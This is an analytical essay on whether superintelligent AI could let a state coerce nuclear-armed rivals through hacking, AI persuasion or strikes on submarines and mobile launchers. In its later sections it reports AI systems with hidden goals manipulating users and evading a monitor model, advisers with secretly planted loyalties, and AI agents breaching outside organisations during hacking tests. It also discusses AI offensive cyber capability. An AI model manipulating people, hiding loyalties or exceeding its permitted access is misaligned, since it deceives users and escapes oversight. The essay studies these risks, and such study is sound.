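The best-known figures come from *Cyber Strategy*, a 2018 book by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. They examined 192 episodes of hacking between rival states and found that eleven, or 5.7 per cent, led to an observable concession.

In later versions of the data, a smaller share of cyber operations produced concessions. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which eleven (4 per cent) produced even a temporary concession. *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, published by the Modern War Institute, extends the data to 2020 and lists 433 incidents, with a concession rate of 2.8 per cent, or about twelve. That is 161 more incidents but only about one more concession.

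All eleven concessions in the Cato paper came when the attacker combined hacking with negotiation, sanctions or military threats. Most came from long American operations against foreign spies, usually Chinese or Russian. A nuclear-armed state will therefore sometimes concede something to a rival that hacks it, but none of these concessions resembled the surrender of a vital interest.

Newsome (2018), reviewing the book *Cyber Strategy*, calls the 5.7 per cent figure misleading because most of the attackers never wanted a concession. A spy who steals the plans of a fighter jet has succeeded, even if the victim's policy doesn't change.

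This objection makes a large difference, because only 10.7 per cent of the incidents in the data up to 2020, about 46, were attempts to degrade or destroy something. Espionage accounts for 61 per cent and minor disruption for 28 per cent. If all twelve concessions had come from those 46 incidents, the success rate would be 26 per cent, which is within the range that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for military threats. The true rate must be lower, since some of the concessions followed other kinds of operation. Still, cyber coercion may be only somewhat less effective than other coercion, which also usually fails.

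Newsome also questions how the book classifies some cases. In 2014 hackers working for North Korea leaked Sony Pictures' files and demanded that it cancel a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un. Cinema chains gave in, and then Sony did too, although it later released the film online. The book counts the attack as a failure, but Newsome thinks it achieved more than that because other studios became warier of offending governments. Either way, the victim was a film company, which could not threaten military retaliation as a nuclear-armed state could.

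A closer precedent is the Obama administration's effort to make North Korea's missile tests fail by hacking the systems that controlled them. Valeriano and Jensen write that the hacking showed what the United States could do and avoided escalation, but did not stop the missile programme.

The data are much weaker evidence about very destructive attacks. No incident up to 2020 scored above six on the researchers' ten-point severity scale, where seven or more means lasting damage to a whole country, or deaths. *Toward a More Coercive Cyber Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that opponents have little incentive to concede because cyberattacks cannot do anything like the damage of a nuclear exchange. If a superintelligence could do damage on that scale, the target would have a much stronger incentive to concede, but also much stronger reasons to threaten nuclear war.

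### Which limits would superintelligence remove?

Access is the limit that better AI seems most likely to overcome. Suppose a hacking team keeps its access to a power company for six months, then needs six months to get back in, so it is inside half the time. If it wants to threaten ten sectors at once, such as electricity, water, banking and railways, and is inside each one half the time, independently of the others, it will be inside all ten only about one day in a thousand (0.5¹⁰).

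Now suppose that the leader's AI needs one day to get back in, while the target's own AI removes it after a week. Each foothold lasts much less time than before, but the leader is inside any one sector seven days out of eight, and inside all ten at once about 26 per cent of the time (0.875¹⁰). With two independent ways into each sector, this rises to about 85 per cent. The result depends on how quickly the attacker gets back in compared with how quickly the defender removes it. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation would no longer apply if the target disconnected its most important systems altogether.

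The leader's threats would be easier to believe if it could quickly find new ways into a target's systems. It could black out a city for an hour, let the target repair the weakness, and do it again the next day by another route. Human hackers can rarely do this, because they may have only one way in. Repairs may already hinder attackers less than they seem to. Another War on the Rocks article notes that most cyberattacks do not use zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. An intruder with a stolen password, for example, loses little when an engineer fixes a flaw the intruder never used.

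AI could also tailor malware to each system in hours rather than months, but predicting the effects would be harder. A blackout stops water pumps, which closes hospitals, and not even the people who run these systems have a complete map of the dependencies. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which Western governments blamed on North Korea, infected hundreds of thousands of computers in many industries around the world. A leading state that meant to cause inconvenience could instead kill people and escalate the conflict more than it intended.

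A leader with superintelligent AI still reveals itself when it makes a demand. The target then knows which country to threaten, and the outcome again depends on which side will run the higher risk of war. The leader may also find it harder to reassure the target, because a target that cannot find the malware cannot check that the leader has removed it. The target then has less reason to think that giving in would end the danger.

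### Damage without a demand

The leader could avoid the problem by demanding nothing. It could gradually make its target poorer and less capable by causing faults that look like bad luck. Machine tools would drift out of adjustment, shipments would go missing, and promising experiments would fail. If this reduced the target's economic growth from 5 to 3 per cent a year, its economy would be about a third smaller after twenty years than it would otherwise have been.

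AI research would be especially tempting to sabotage, because researchers expect many of their experiments to fail and might not suspect interference. Slowing a rival's research by a fifth for three years would add about seven months to the leader's head start, as much as the average lag that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models. The rival could try to sabotage the leader's AI projects in the same way.

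This is sabotage rather than coercion, and it would not by itself give the leading state control of anything. North Korea, for example, has remained independent through decades of poverty. But a weaker target might fall so far behind in conventional weapons that it could no longer resist in a place like the Taiwan Strait. The damage would then help another kind of pressure work.

A campaign of cyber sabotage would be difficult to keep secret for decades. Researchers discovered Stuxnet after it had spread to computers around the world, although it damaged only the centrifuges at Natanz. A suspicious government could repeat some experiments on machines never connected to a network and compare the results. If it discovered twenty years of sabotage, it would treat the whole campaign as a single attack, and its leaders would probably be much angrier than about any one broken machine.

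### What AI systems can do now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models hacking tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each worth at least eight hours of expert work, on every attempt, so the test could no longer show where its limits were.

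AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

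A later version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around the kind of computers that control industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost complete the company network on average. Skilled hacking is also becoming cheap, even for countries without the best AI. The same article reports that one long run cost about $85 with an older Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

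These results are weak evidence about what would happen to a well-defended state. AISI started the models inside the network, so they did not have to break in. The designers had built a complete chain of weaknesses into it, which a real network may not have. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

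The ranges also let a model try again after a failure. A government attacking ten separate networks at once might get only one chance before its target was on full alert. If it had a 60 per cent chance of taking over each one, it would take over all ten less than 1 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Even a perfect score would show only that a model could take over a network, not that a government would give up territory to get the network back.

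### Would AI help defenders as much?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls it a big open question whether AI will ultimately favour cyber attackers or defenders. Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can give their AI the source code, network plans and permission to test everything, while attackers have to work from outside and stay hidden. Defenders can also repair software before anyone uses it.

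AI already helps defenders find and fix software faults on a small scale. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Anthropic gave large technology, security and financial organisations early access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part.

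That programme shows why parity between attack and defence might not help the target of a superintelligent rival. An American company decided who could use the model, and it did not include the Chinese or Russian militaries. Repairs to Linux, which anyone may use, also protect Chinese and Russian servers, but nobody outside China is going to repair the software in Chinese power stations.

The target would therefore defend itself with weaker AI than the leader used to attack it. If a system had 1,000 flaws and the target's AI repaired 99 per cent of them, ten would remain. If the leader's AI found half of those, it would have five ways in. The real number might be lower, since flaws that the target's AI missed would probably be hard for the leader's AI to find too. Once inside, the intruder would also have to get past alarms and internal barriers. But repairs can be slow, particularly for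 industrial equipment that runs for decades and that its owners are reluctant to switch off for an update.

The target also has defences that need no AI. It can put manual switches back in its substations, keep paper records and take its research laboratories offline. These measures make the country less efficient, which might satisfy the leader, but they would also make it much harder for the leader to shut the whole country down. The leader would probably be strongest in the first months after a large advance in its AI, before the target had made these changes.

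### When might a cyberattack draw a nuclear reply?

No nuclear-armed state has published a rule that a particular cyberattack would lead to nuclear war, but some of their policies leave more room for a nuclear response than others.

| State | Published policy | How a cyberattack might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", to defend vital interests | By doing damage on a strategic scale |
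| Russia | May respond to conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or to action against sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond | By disabling those sites, or by accompanying a conventional attack |
| China | Promises never to use nuclear weapons first | Officially, in no way |

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians, on infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or their control and warning systems. It did not say whether a cyberattack could qualify, but the wording seems broad enough to include one. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration referred more cautiously to a "narrow range" of high-consequence attacks.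 It considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it because rivals could do strategic damage by non-nuclear means.

Russia's November 2024 policy is more specific. Malware alone might not count as aggression with conventional weapons, but the clause on sites needed for a nuclear response covers both state and military facilities and does not specify a type of weapon. The policy also lists dangers that Russia's nuclear forces exist to deter, including the destruction of environmentally hazardous facilities where this could cause a disaster. Sabotage of a chemical plant could fit that description.

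The Pentagon doubts that China's promise would hold in every case. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, it has said that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of China's nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike. This is a rival's estimate, and Chinese officials reject it.

These policies are vague on purpose. None specifies how many deaths, or how many weeks without electricity, would be too many, so a leader cannot plan to stay just below the limit. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers showed that the real threshold can be higher than the published one, but a leader would be unwise to assume it always is.

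As with other kinds of pressure, a nuclear threat would be most believable if the regime's survival was at stake, or if the attack looked like the start of a disarming strike, as any intrusion into NC3 might. It could also be believable if the attack caused mass death, for example through a winter blackout that stopped heating, water and hospitals across the country for weeks. Even then, a nuclear reply would not restore power. The target would more likely begin by raising the alert level of its forces or attacking the leader's satellites, data centres and undersea cables. Any of these steps could escalate out of control, as Schelling described.

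The target would also need to know who had attacked it. If the attacker can deny responsibility, an intentional nuclear response is less likely, but the target might blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests. A government could one day be held responsible for a similar intrusion that nobody had ordered.

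### How people respond to cyberattacks

So far, governments have been restrained. Of the 272 operations in the Cato paper, 89 drew a cyber reply within a year, and 54 of those replies were minor. States sometimes hack to avoid doing something worse. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet, a wave of attacks hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much safer than a missile strike. In 2022 Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause over destructive Iranian hacking, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

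Borghard and Lonergan cite only two cases in which a state used military force in response to hacking. The United States launched drone strikes on Islamic State hackers in 2015, and Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither group could retaliate on the scale of a state.

Experiments suggest that the small amount of damage only partly explains this restraint. In a survey published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that had the same effects but used different means. People were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, and seemed to regard hacking as a different kind of act. Schneider had earlier studied wargames that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, and found that the players, many of them experienced officials, were also reluctant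 to answer cyberattacks with force.

Deaths appear to weaken this restraint. In a 2022 study, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only if they killed people, and anger explained the response better than fear did. The retaliation was conventional, and the public does not make nuclear decisions. But the pattern is a problem for a leader hoping to coerce by hacking, because the attacks people tolerate best are also the least likely to make a government surrender anything vital.

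In 2023 Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results of a wargame with 580 players, set in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to hacking. They did not rush to use their weapons, though some gave more authority to local commanders or to automated systems. More worryingly, teams that had a secret way into the rival's systems tended to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces, because they were confident that the access would work. A government whose superintelligent AI predicted that an attack was certain to succeed might be tempted in the same way, and would have no safe way to test the prediction.

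## Could AI persuasion change what a nuclear-armed state is willing to defend?

In April 1962, about nine in ten voters in mainland France approved independence for Algeria, which French law had treated as part of France since 1848. France had tested its first atomic bomb two years earlier and still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Algeria. It gave up the territory because, after more than seven years of war, most French people and their president no longer thought it was worth keeping.

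A state with superintelligent AI might try to cause such a change of mind deliberately. Economic and cyber pressure make holding out more damaging, and the target can respond by threatening nuclear war. Persuasion would instead lower v, the value the target's leaders place on the stake in the earlier model of risk taking, or help replace those leaders with people who value it less. The arsenal would remain intact, but nobody with authority over it would want to use it. In the earlier example, v had to fall from 200 to below 50, so a slight change of opinion would not be enough.

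### Whom would the leading state have to persuade?

The leading state could try to influence the general public, the people who shape policy (officials, officers and experts), or the few people who control nuclear use.

| Group | What persuasion would have to achieve | How a closed political system changes the task |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A lasting change in what millions of people want, strong enough to move the government | Censors block the easiest routes, and citizens cannot vote the government out |
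| Elites | Agreement among people who know the subject well and have built careers on it | Outsiders have fewer ways in, but one convinced ruler can change policy quickly |
| People who control nuclear use | Reliable influence over particular individuals, possibly at short notice | Guards and colleagues watch them closely, and outsiders may not know who they are |

Voters in a democracy rarely decide questions of nuclear strategy, but they can elect a government that would abandon an ally or give up a disputed island. Chinese and North Korean citizens can't replace their governments this way, so even if a foreign power persuaded most of them, their governments might respond with more repression rather than a new policy.

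The Soviet Union shows how elite persuasion can work in a closed system. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the influence of Western and Soviet scientists who met at conferences and argued for arms control. The scientists had trouble getting their ideas to the top of such a centralised state, but a leader who accepted them faced little organised opposition. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, partly on scientists' advice, while the United States went on testing. He resumed them in February 1987, so he could still change his mind.

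The people who control nuclear use are the hardest to influence reliably. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A foreign persuader would have to win over the prime minister long before any crisis to affect those orders. An AI that could talk 90 per cent of people into anything would transform politics, but it would have only a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of stopping all five commanders in a group where each could retaliate independently.

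### How persuasive is AI today?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the general public. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's side than a control group did. The paper estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Among participants surveyed again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

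The AI was most persuasive when it filled its messages with factual claims, many of which were wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each person, but the models had little more than a participant's opinions and basic demographic details. A superintelligence with years of a minister's private messages would have much more information to use.

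Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers predicted that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, even a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. Better training after that stage made a bigger difference, adding 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o. Neither trend suggests that AI will achieve anything like mind control, though a superintelligence might find methods that current models don't use.

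*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some came back for coaching and could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

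| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Today's AI would therefore lose much of its advantage with a minister who reads a two-page summary and thinks about it overnight.

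The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 people who had taken part in the opinion experiments five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The AI no longer had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

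### From a survey answer to a vital interest

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second experiment, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A leading state might therefore find it easier to mobilise a target's existing peace movement than to change its generals' minds.

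Persuasion also shifts people's views less on questions they already care about. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured the other candidate, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump's moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The effects were weaker a month later. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the results may not carry over to real politics.

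Decisions about vital interests differ from these experiments much more than voting does. Participants risked a few pounds at most, and no colleague or intelligence service argued the other side. A leader who decides to give up territory has to win the support of the army, the party and the police. When Charles de Gaulle moved towards Algerian independence, four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to stop him. The coup failed within days, but a less popular leader might have been overthrown.

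Researchers know almost nothing about how well AI would persuade people in the states most likely to be targeted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies of AI persuasion have mostly used British and American participants and asked about public policy. Chinese officers and North Korean party members might be more resistant, because they have heard the official position all their lives and would risk their careers, or worse, by questioning it. If they did change their minds, they might hide it, which would make it hard for the leading state to know whether its campaign was working.

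Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than single ones. If each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the total shift survives from one month to the next, one conversation a month would produce a shift that levels off at about 17 points (10 ÷ 0.6). With one a day, the same calculation gives more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, so each conversation would have to become less effective. Nobody has measured how quickly that would happen, which is an important gap because Dario Amodei's scenario of takeover by propaganda relies on AI agents that talk to people for years.

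The fading of persuasion also matters less if the decision cannot be undone. A government that stayed persuaded for a month, and in that time let a province hold an independence referendum, might be unable to take the province back afterwards. To exploit this, the leading state would need to time its campaign well and convince enough of the leadership at once.

### What have foreign influence operations achieved?

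Nuclear-armed states have tried to influence one another's politics since the start of the Cold War. One of Moscow's best-known successes was its campaign against the neutron bomb, an American warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation. The campaign ran through friendly newspapers and peace groups, and in April 1978 Jimmy Carter postponed production. Carter also had doubts of his own, and West Germany was reluctant to commit to hosting the weapon. Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981.

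Moscow then tried to stop NATO from putting new American missiles in Western Europe. It supported parts of a peace movement that brought millions of people onto the streets in 1983. Most of the protesters feared nuclear war without Soviet encouragement. But British and West German voters re-elected governments that supported the missiles, and the first missiles arrived that November.

Russia's interference in the 2016 American election is the closest example of an attempt to replace a nuclear-armed state's leadership. Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media and leaked emails stolen from Democrats. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users with what those users had seen on the platform. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and they found no meaningful link between exposure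 and changes in attitudes or voting. The stolen emails may have mattered more. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that the emails changed news coverage enough that they probably helped Trump win.

Even if she is right, Russia gained less than it might have hoped. In 2017 Congress passed a law restricting the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. A foreign power that helps a friendly candidate win still has to deal with the rest of the government, and its interference may make concessions politically harder.

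Audiences in closed countries are hard to reach but can be receptive. By the 1980s, surveys of Soviet travellers suggested that roughly a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio stations in a typical week, although Moscow spent heavily on jamming them. People tuned in because they did not trust their own newspapers. The broadcasts probably helped discredit the Soviet system, but this took decades, and nobody can separate their effect from that of consumer shortages. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to spread damaging stories about Xi Jinping's government on Chinese social media. Chinese policy did not visibly change as a result.

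Most of these operations used one-way messages. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message written by one. Covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold conversations, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts. The record of these operations may therefore understate how well AI could persuade people who are willing to talk to it, but it remains a good guide to how hard it is to find those people and turn their opinions into policy.

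### Would AI persuasion cause agreement or division?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks subversion is a more serious danger than the end of nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he guesses that advanced AI's most worrying effects on national security will be the spread of weapons of mass destruction to more people and "mass subversion". By this he means influence campaigns, often by individuals and small groups, that spread so much distrust that a society can no longer act together.

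He ranks these dangers higher partly because he considers a disarming first strike or a near-perfect missile defence very unlikely, while information technology is already helping to spread distrust. Governments would also struggle to agree on limits because they would be tempted to use the same methods, and a divided society would be worse at dealing with every other problem AI caused.

Fearon calls it "fanciful" to expect AI to persuade large majorities of whatever its owner wants. He thinks it is more likely to increase scepticism and division. If so, AI could weaken a nuclear-armed state without making it obedient. Its parliament might argue for years about replacing old submarines, and its allies might stop relying on it. But a faction that wanted to surrender something vital would face other factions that believed none of its arguments. Internal conflict could also weaken control over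 the state's nuclear weapons, which would endanger the leading state too.

His prediction seems strongest if many groups use persuasive AI against one another. It is less clear what would happen if one state had far better AI than everyone else. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but no rival AI was arguing back.

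A foreign power might also benefit from dividing a rival's public. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models domestic elites who can pay to change public opinion but do not know which policies they will want later. In the version with a single elite, any attempt to influence the public pushes it towards an even split, and cheaper persuasion gets it there sooner. An evenly divided public is easier to tip towards whichever policy the elite wants next. The model assumes majority rule, so it doesn't apply well to China or North Korea. In a democracy, a foreign state could similarly encourage division for years, then give one side a small push when a particular decision came up.

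Fearon considers the possibility of AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders or the staff of its nuclear command system. He admits he does not know what could be done about it. But he doubts that nuclear weapons would even be among the top five problems in a world where such control was possible.

### Could leaders rely on AI advisers of their own?

A government that expected manipulation could give its leaders AI advisers to check what they heard. These advisers might have an advantage over a foreign persuader because leaders would trust them more and because they could argue for the truth. Experiments suggest that such advisers would help, but for reasons other than these.

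Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, asked 120 people to make decisions such as whom to hire and where to invest, with help from an AI. Sometimes the AI had a hidden goal, and in those cases it steered people to its intended choice 65.4 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 30.4 per cent when a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation. The second AI was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for a state that has fallen behind in AI.

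Halving the manipulator's success rate can matter even more when several people decide together. Suppose a foreign AI has to win over four members of a seven-person leadership. If it succeeds with each member 65.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it has an 81 per cent chance of getting a majority. If its success rate with each member drops to 30.4 per cent, that chance falls to 13 per cent. The added protection of a group decision disappears if one ruler makes every important decision, or if all seven rely on the same faulty adviser.

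The gap between those two models was tiny compared with the gap between ordinary AI and a superintelligence. Wachowiak and colleagues' monitor looked for signs of manipulation in the conversation. A much better persuader might leave none, for instance by choosing only true facts that supported the same conclusion. It could also work through people nobody suspected. Even if the target's leaders refused to talk to a foreign AI, they would still meet diplomats and business executives who had rehearsed with it.

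Truth probably doesn't give an adviser much of an advantage either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time. Arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident of their answer.

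Leaders get very little feedback on the questions that matter most here. After a president gives up an island, nobody can tell him whether the rival would have gone to war over it. An AI adviser might be wrong about such things for years without damage to its reputation.

Warnings may help people resist manipulation. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), timely warnings made people less likely to follow manipulative advice, but no better at recognising the manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that showing users the manipulation reduced its effect on their beliefs, but warns that such tools could make people think it is safe to keep talking. A cautious government might do better to end the conversation than to rely on warnings.

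Too much suspicion is harmful too. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, the warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice when the AI was honest. In a nuclear crisis, an overcautious adviser might tell a leader to ignore a rival's sincere assurance that a missile launch was only a test.

The AI adviser might also secretly serve the rival's interests. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose 2025 report Fearon cites, feared that leaders or officials might use AI systems with hidden loyalties to seize power in their own country. A foreign developer could build similar loyalties into models it sold or gave away. Training a domestic model on the answers of a rival's model, which is one of the cheapest ways to catch up, might also pass on some of the rival's bias. A state far behind in AI would have the greatest need for a strong adviser and the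 most difficulty building one without foreign help. It could compare the answers of several weaker models with different origins, but someone would still have to decide which one to believe when they disagreed.

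## Could superintelligence take away the ability to retaliate?

Economic, cyber and persuasive pressure all leave the target's arsenal in place, so the target can always respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares such a contest to an auction in which each side's bid is the risk of nuclear war it is willing to accept.

A state with superintelligence could try to take away a rival's ability to retaliate by destroying its weapons, disabling its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or intercepting whatever it launched. If one of these methods worked well enough, or several did in combination, the rival could no longer compete in raising the risk of nuclear war, and the leading state would no longer need to keep its demands small.

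### Finding the submarines

American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. A sensor has to pass fairly close to a boat to detect it, and meanwhile the boat may move into water that the searchers have already checked. As Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), the chance of finding a moving submarine therefore rises with time but never reaches 100 per cent. The standard formula for a random search is

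P = 1 − e^(−c)

where c is the area the sensors have swept divided by the area where the submarine could be. If the searchers sweep an area equal to the whole zone, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding the boat. If they sweep three times that area, the chance is 95 per cent. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of finding each of five boats would find all five only 77 per cent of the time, and it would then have to keep following them until it was ready to attack.

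Background noise makes submarines harder to find. Software searching a large area has to judge thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine. If it made a million judgements an hour and wrongly reported a submarine in one of every 10,000, it would produce 100 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines.

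In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes the most plausible way AI could help find submarines. Software would combine sonar recordings, readings from magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar images of the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface. Underwater drones would patrol continuously and share what they found.

Several researchers doubt that this would change much. Sanchez concludes in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* that new technology is highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Of the methods Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors and satellites, only AI analysis of passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. Stefanick accepts that satellite radar can detect some wakes but finds no evidence that it could reliably track boats moving slowly at great depth.

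The target can also make the search more dangerous. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in nearby seas, called bastions, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. They can also install new sensors there much more easily than a distant rival can. The main threat to the bastions is the American attack submarine fleet, which shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Drones might replace some of the missing submarines, but today's models have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances.

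Some countermeasures are simple. A navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker to create a decoy. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow them.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. But the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) describes a study that looked 30 years ahead and found that their advantages would probably disappear. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

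The change could be gradual or temporary. *Fluid Foundations* treats the ocean's transparency as a matter of degree, and civilian climate research is helping to increase it. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to respond, but it eventually built quieter submarines and kept more of them near home.

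### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because satellites can photograph them. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them.

But a launcher can drive away before a missile lands. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the leader would need about 100 warheads to cover that area. After ten minutes, the leader would need only about 11. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. The real numbers would be lower because launchers mostly stay on roads.

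The leader therefore needs to look often and strike quickly. Satellite coverage has improved fast, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. In the early 1990s, two French satellites could photograph a given place once a day. The American company Planet has 21 satellites that can do so six times a day, and it plans to raise that to 30 times. Even 30 visits a day leave an average gap of 48 minutes, which is long enough to lose track of a launcher. Radar satellites can also see at night and through cloud. *AI and ISR* claims that a moderately sized constellation of them could almost continuously watch most of the places where launchers are likely to operate.

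In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other researchers vastly underestimate how hard this tracking would be, because they implicitly assume that launcher crews will do their job badly. According to Lalwani, the countermeasures MacDonald describes include putting netting over roads and building decoy vehicles that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, the target could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, then move its launchers during those gaps.

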